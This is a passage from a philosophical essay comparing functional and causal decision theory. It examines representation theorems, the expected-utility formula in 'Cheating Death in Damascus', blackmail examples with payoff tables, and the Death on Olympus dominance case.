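because *do* gives the node the value a. It no longer matters that the agent rarely refuses anyone when her function outputs "refuse". The policy version of FDT invites the same treatment, since an agent using equation (5) compares whole policies and nobody would expect supposing a policy to make one particular act certain.

Whether the repair also makes the probabilities coherent depends on what we take a claim to be. Philosophers often treat a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Then every output the function doesn't have corresponds to the same empty set, and no coherent probability function can give the empty set a probability of 1. If we instead treat a claim as a set of assignments of values to the variables in the agent's model, each output corresponds to a different, nonempty set, and the altered copy has coherent probabilities. The repair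 therefore requires treating claims as sets of assignments, but this doesn't remove the conflict with the axioms of arithmetic that Schwarz pointed out.

To prove the theorem for outputs, someone would have to not only meet these two conditions but also restate Joyce's axioms as constraints on preferences among outputs and show that they are reasonable. An agent who follows equation (4) ranks outputs by expected utility by definition, whereas a representation theorem is supposed to derive that ranking from simpler principles. Schwarz asks which of CDT's principles about preference an FDT agent would reject, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say.

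Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, offer a possible model for such a proof. They start from an agent's preferences over interventions of the kind that Pearl's *do* represents. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can construct a causal model that represents her judgments about what causes what. One could try to extend this to interventions on function nodes. An experimenter can learn whether the fisherman prefers to have his barometer jammed at "high" or "low" by offering him the choice. But no one can offer an agent a different output for a fixed function, so her preferences among outputs would have to come from what she says or imagines. Such a theorem would also identify only the dependencies she believes in, without showing that those beliefs are accurate.

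The largest gap is between preferring an output and performing an act. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would be better for the agent's function to output "refuse" on receiving a letter, because then she would probably not receive one. He can still deny that this gives her a reason to refuse now. Schwarz says that someone who is already being blackmailed can't choose not to be blackmailed. A theorem about outputs would assume that an agent should act on her ranking of them, which the causal decision theorist disputes.

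It isn't clear how much support FDT would gain from a theorem. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can't justify the rule of maximizing expected utility, and don't explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. If they are right, representation theorems give CDT and EDT no better foundation than FDT has. Schwarz regards a theorem for FDT as optional, and objects mainly to the claim that Joyce's carries over without trouble. An FDT agent still maximizes an expected value, and Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on how well such agents do. But they haven't shown that FDT differs from CDT only in a parameter that Joyce left open.

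### The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus*

The confusion between outputs and acts also affects the simpler formula that Soares and Levinstein give in *Cheating Death in Damascus*:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])  (6)

Here s is a state of the world, and o[a, s] is the outcome of doing a in that state. The probabilities come from supposing that the function outputs a, but the utilities come from supposing that the agent performs a in every state, including states in which this node doesn't control what she does. In equation (4), V is a variable in the altered copy, so its value depends on what she does in that copy.

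The formulas agree in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, where the node always controls the act, but they can disagree when it doesn't. One example is a version of the mechanical blackmail case in which the blackmailer recognizes only half of the people who would pay but still has a 0.09% error rate for people who would refuse. Under equation (4), an agent whose node is set to "pay" gets a letter half the time and pays only then. Under equation (6), the agent loses the $1,000 whether or not a letter comes, if we read "pay" as the act of paying.

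| | Equation (4) | Equation (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−$1,000) = −$500 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | 0.0009 × (−$1,000,000) = −$900 | −$900 |
| Choice | Pay | Refuse |

Levinstein and Soares read the formula this way in XOR blackmail, so they deduct the payment from the agent's outcome even when she gets no letter about termites. If she has a 10% chance of termites, they would value paying at −$101,000, but by equation (4) it is worth −$100,900. She refuses either way, because refusing is worth −$100,000.

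The paper's calculation for Murder Lesion doesn't follow equation (6), which values shooting at 2. The paper instead gives 2 − 2y, where y is the chance that a built-in tendency determines the act. This multiplies the 2 by 1 − y, the chance that the agent's function controls what she does, as equation (4) requires.

We can reconcile the two formulas by reading a in o[a, s] as an output of the agent's function. The output "pay on receiving the letter" costs nothing in a state where no letter arrives, so the table's value for paying becomes −$500. The state s must then also specify what the function outputs on other observations, since one of those outputs may determine her act.

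In a preprint of the journal version, Levinstein and Soares keep o[a, s] as it was. In the workshop paper they had argued in words that an agent with termites who paid would lose "a million and a thousand dollars", and the preprint adds the full sum over states. It also adds a formula for an agent who is unsure which dependency graph is right:

U(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(Gᵢ) · P(s | doᵢ(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

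The agent averages over candidate graphs Gᵢ, each with its own *do* operator, as in Levinstein and Soares's fuller causal formula, but she still scores every outcome as if she had performed a. The function node's name still contains a single G, and Levinstein and Soares don't explain what that G refers to when she is unsure of the graph.

### Dominance

Causal decision theorists can also defend their rule by appeal to dominance, without any representation theorem. An option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, whatever the rest of the world is like. We can't apply this definition until we know what to hold fixed when we switch options. The answer depends on how we construct hypotheticals, which is why CDT and FDT agents disagreed about which option dominates in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares add an evidential version, on which a dominates b if E(V | a) is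 greater than E(V | b), so that refraining dominates smoking in the smoking lesion problem. This is a looser use of "dominates", because it compares averages rather than individual cases.

Levinstein and Soares give an example, Death on Olympus, in which a causally dominated option has the best result. Death, a perfect predictor, has already chosen where to wait for the agent. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. She values survival at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. After subtracting the price of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

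| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

A CDT agent compares her options within each column. Climbing is the worst option in all three, so she goes to one of the cities and gets nothing. An FDT agent holds fixed that Death predicts her correctly, which leaves only the cells on the diagonal. Climbing is then worth $500 and each city is worth $0, so she climbs. An EDT agent climbs too, because conditional on her going to any of the three places, Death is waiting for her there.

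Levinstein and Soares consider this a counterexample to every standard version of CDT. A causal decision theorist can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that wherever Death is waiting, the climber would have done better in one of the cities. Neither side can settle this by appealing to dominance, because each defines it differently. The example counts against CDT only if we already think the climber should choose by what she knows she will get, which is $500 on the mountain and nothing in either city.
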